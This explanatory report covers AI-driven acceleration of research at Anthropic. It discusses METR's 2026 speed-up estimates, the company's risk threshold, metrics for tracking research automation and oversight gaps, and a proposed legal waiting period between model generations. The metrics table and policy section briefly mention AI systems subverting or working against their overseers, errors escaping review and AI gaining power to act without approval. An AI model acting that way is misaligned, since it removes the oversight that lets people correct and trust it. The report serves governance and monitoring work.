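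Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is much less capable in real work than these trends suggest. He found that the length of the research tasks AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results had predicted. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures, so his data come mainly from OpenAI and Google and do not directly contradict the findings about Anthropic.

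### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the speed of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks inside the company with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

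METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the published evidence consists of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Estimates of the speedup vary with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |
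| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores | About 1.4 times |

Ord's figure comes from the objection Rodriguez considers strongest. Mythos was trained in a much larger run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. A steeper line through the scores may therefore reflect a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the one part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

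Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rodriguez mentions a third possibility, that Anthropic was just catching up. She reports that Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

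METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that they cannot explain why it lasted.

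The evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish for the 80% figure is thin. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to code on its own for hours. Several researchers told METR that AI had made their area much faster, and one said that people could now "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what worked. Both observations fit METR's conclusion, but neither is enough to derive the 80% figure, which METR calls very uncertain.

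Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable concern if the details would work at other companies. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR on the most important question, whether AI caused the speed-up.

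METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. But progress could accelerate further if AI takes over more research tasks. METR found no significant shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times and has little confidence in this finding. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team had some internal disagreements.

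Even if the estimate is right, it is better evidence of when full automation will arrive than of what will follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) changed his automation forecast substantially because AI was better at research than he had realised and improving faster, but he changed his view of an intelligence explosion only moderately. A doubling of progress rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent any speed-up, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

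### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", which would leave the company below its threshold. METR reviewed the private version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

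METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. Its May 2026 review found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

Later estimates rose as they included newer models. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and its estimate in the documentation for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR also had scores for new unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. Outsiders who saw only released models could more easily conclude that Mythos had caused a single jump.

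These estimates differ less than a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" suggests, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny next to a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of baseline matters more than that difference. METR compared recent progress with the average pace of an earlier period, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. A speed-up of 2 by METR's measure could therefore be less than 2 by Anthropic's. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, still concluded from the report and the policy together that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

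On 2 November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the documentation concerns a single model and the amended prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

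It makes sense to count expectations because a company that waited for proof might take its precautions too late. A benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, and Anthropic told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are harder for others to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

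The policy says that in this situation Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and systematically test whether its models share its aims. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

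### Metrics for research automation

A single number for the pace of progress does not show whether people still understand the research. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a wider set of metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* to track how much of the work AI does, how this affects progress, and the "oversight gap", which is the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. The table lists most of their metrics and what each could help detect.

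| Metric | What it could help to detect |
|---|---|
| AI's results on research tests | AI becoming able to do more of the work, before companies rely on it |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Test results that don't carry over to real work |
| Staff surveys | Capabilities teams gaining more from AI than safety teams |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI moving from carrying out research to directing it |
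| How researchers spend their time | Work that still needs people, and time left for oversight |
| Later checks on past oversight | AI errors that got through human review |
| Incidents of AI subversion | AI systems working against the people in charge |
| Number of researchers, and capital's share of spending | Computers replacing staff |
| How companies divide their computing power | A shift between uses such as experiments and training |
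| Lists of what AI has permission to do | AI gaining the power to act without approval |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, because none of them tracks automation perfectly. For example, in the imaginary laboratory where AI did 90% of the tasks, records of researchers' time would show that people still limited the laboratory's speed. If AI made more of the important decisions and reviewers also found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

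Some metrics take little effort to collect. Companies already know how many researchers they employ, and outsiders can estimate the number from public sources. Checking afterwards how well oversight worked takes much more effort, because someone has to search old work for mistakes that reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, possibly publishing only industry totals. This could also help with a problem METR encountered at Anthropic, where the most informative evidence was too sensitive to publish.

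Benchmarks are becoming somewhat less useful, which makes better measurement more urgent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI has proposed a measure that does not depend on a set of tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the company published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked others to do the same.

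Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining error. If the average error per token, using natural logarithms, is *L*, the perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always divided its probability equally between ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Companies could track this figure for years without running out of difficult questions, but to compare models fairly they would have to use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Pretraining perplexity also doesn't measure improvements from later reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

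### A legal waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the United States Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new leading model to help build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the self-improvement loop and give people time to study each model. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

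This is a proposal, not yet a bill. One advantage over a ban on RSI is that lawmakers wouldn't need to decide how much human involvement still counts as RSI or measure how much of the progress AI had caused. The rule would instead set a minimum generation time. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule would limit how often improvements feed back into research, but each improvement could still be large.

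The rule would still need definitions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work is safety research and which makes future models more capable. The same experiment might do both. Outsiders also cannot independently confirm that Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks, as Amodei announced in his essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that the plan contains no safeguard against the officials who would enforce it. He also expects such rules to favour large companies that can afford many lawyers.

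The waiting period would be hardest to apply to a model that never stops learning, because the rule depends on training ending and a new model appearing on a particular date. If a company updated one model every night, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, a regulator would have to decide which updates produced a new model. If every update did, the wait would restart each night and the company could never use the model for research. If none did, the company could avoid the wait by updating the same model indefinitely.
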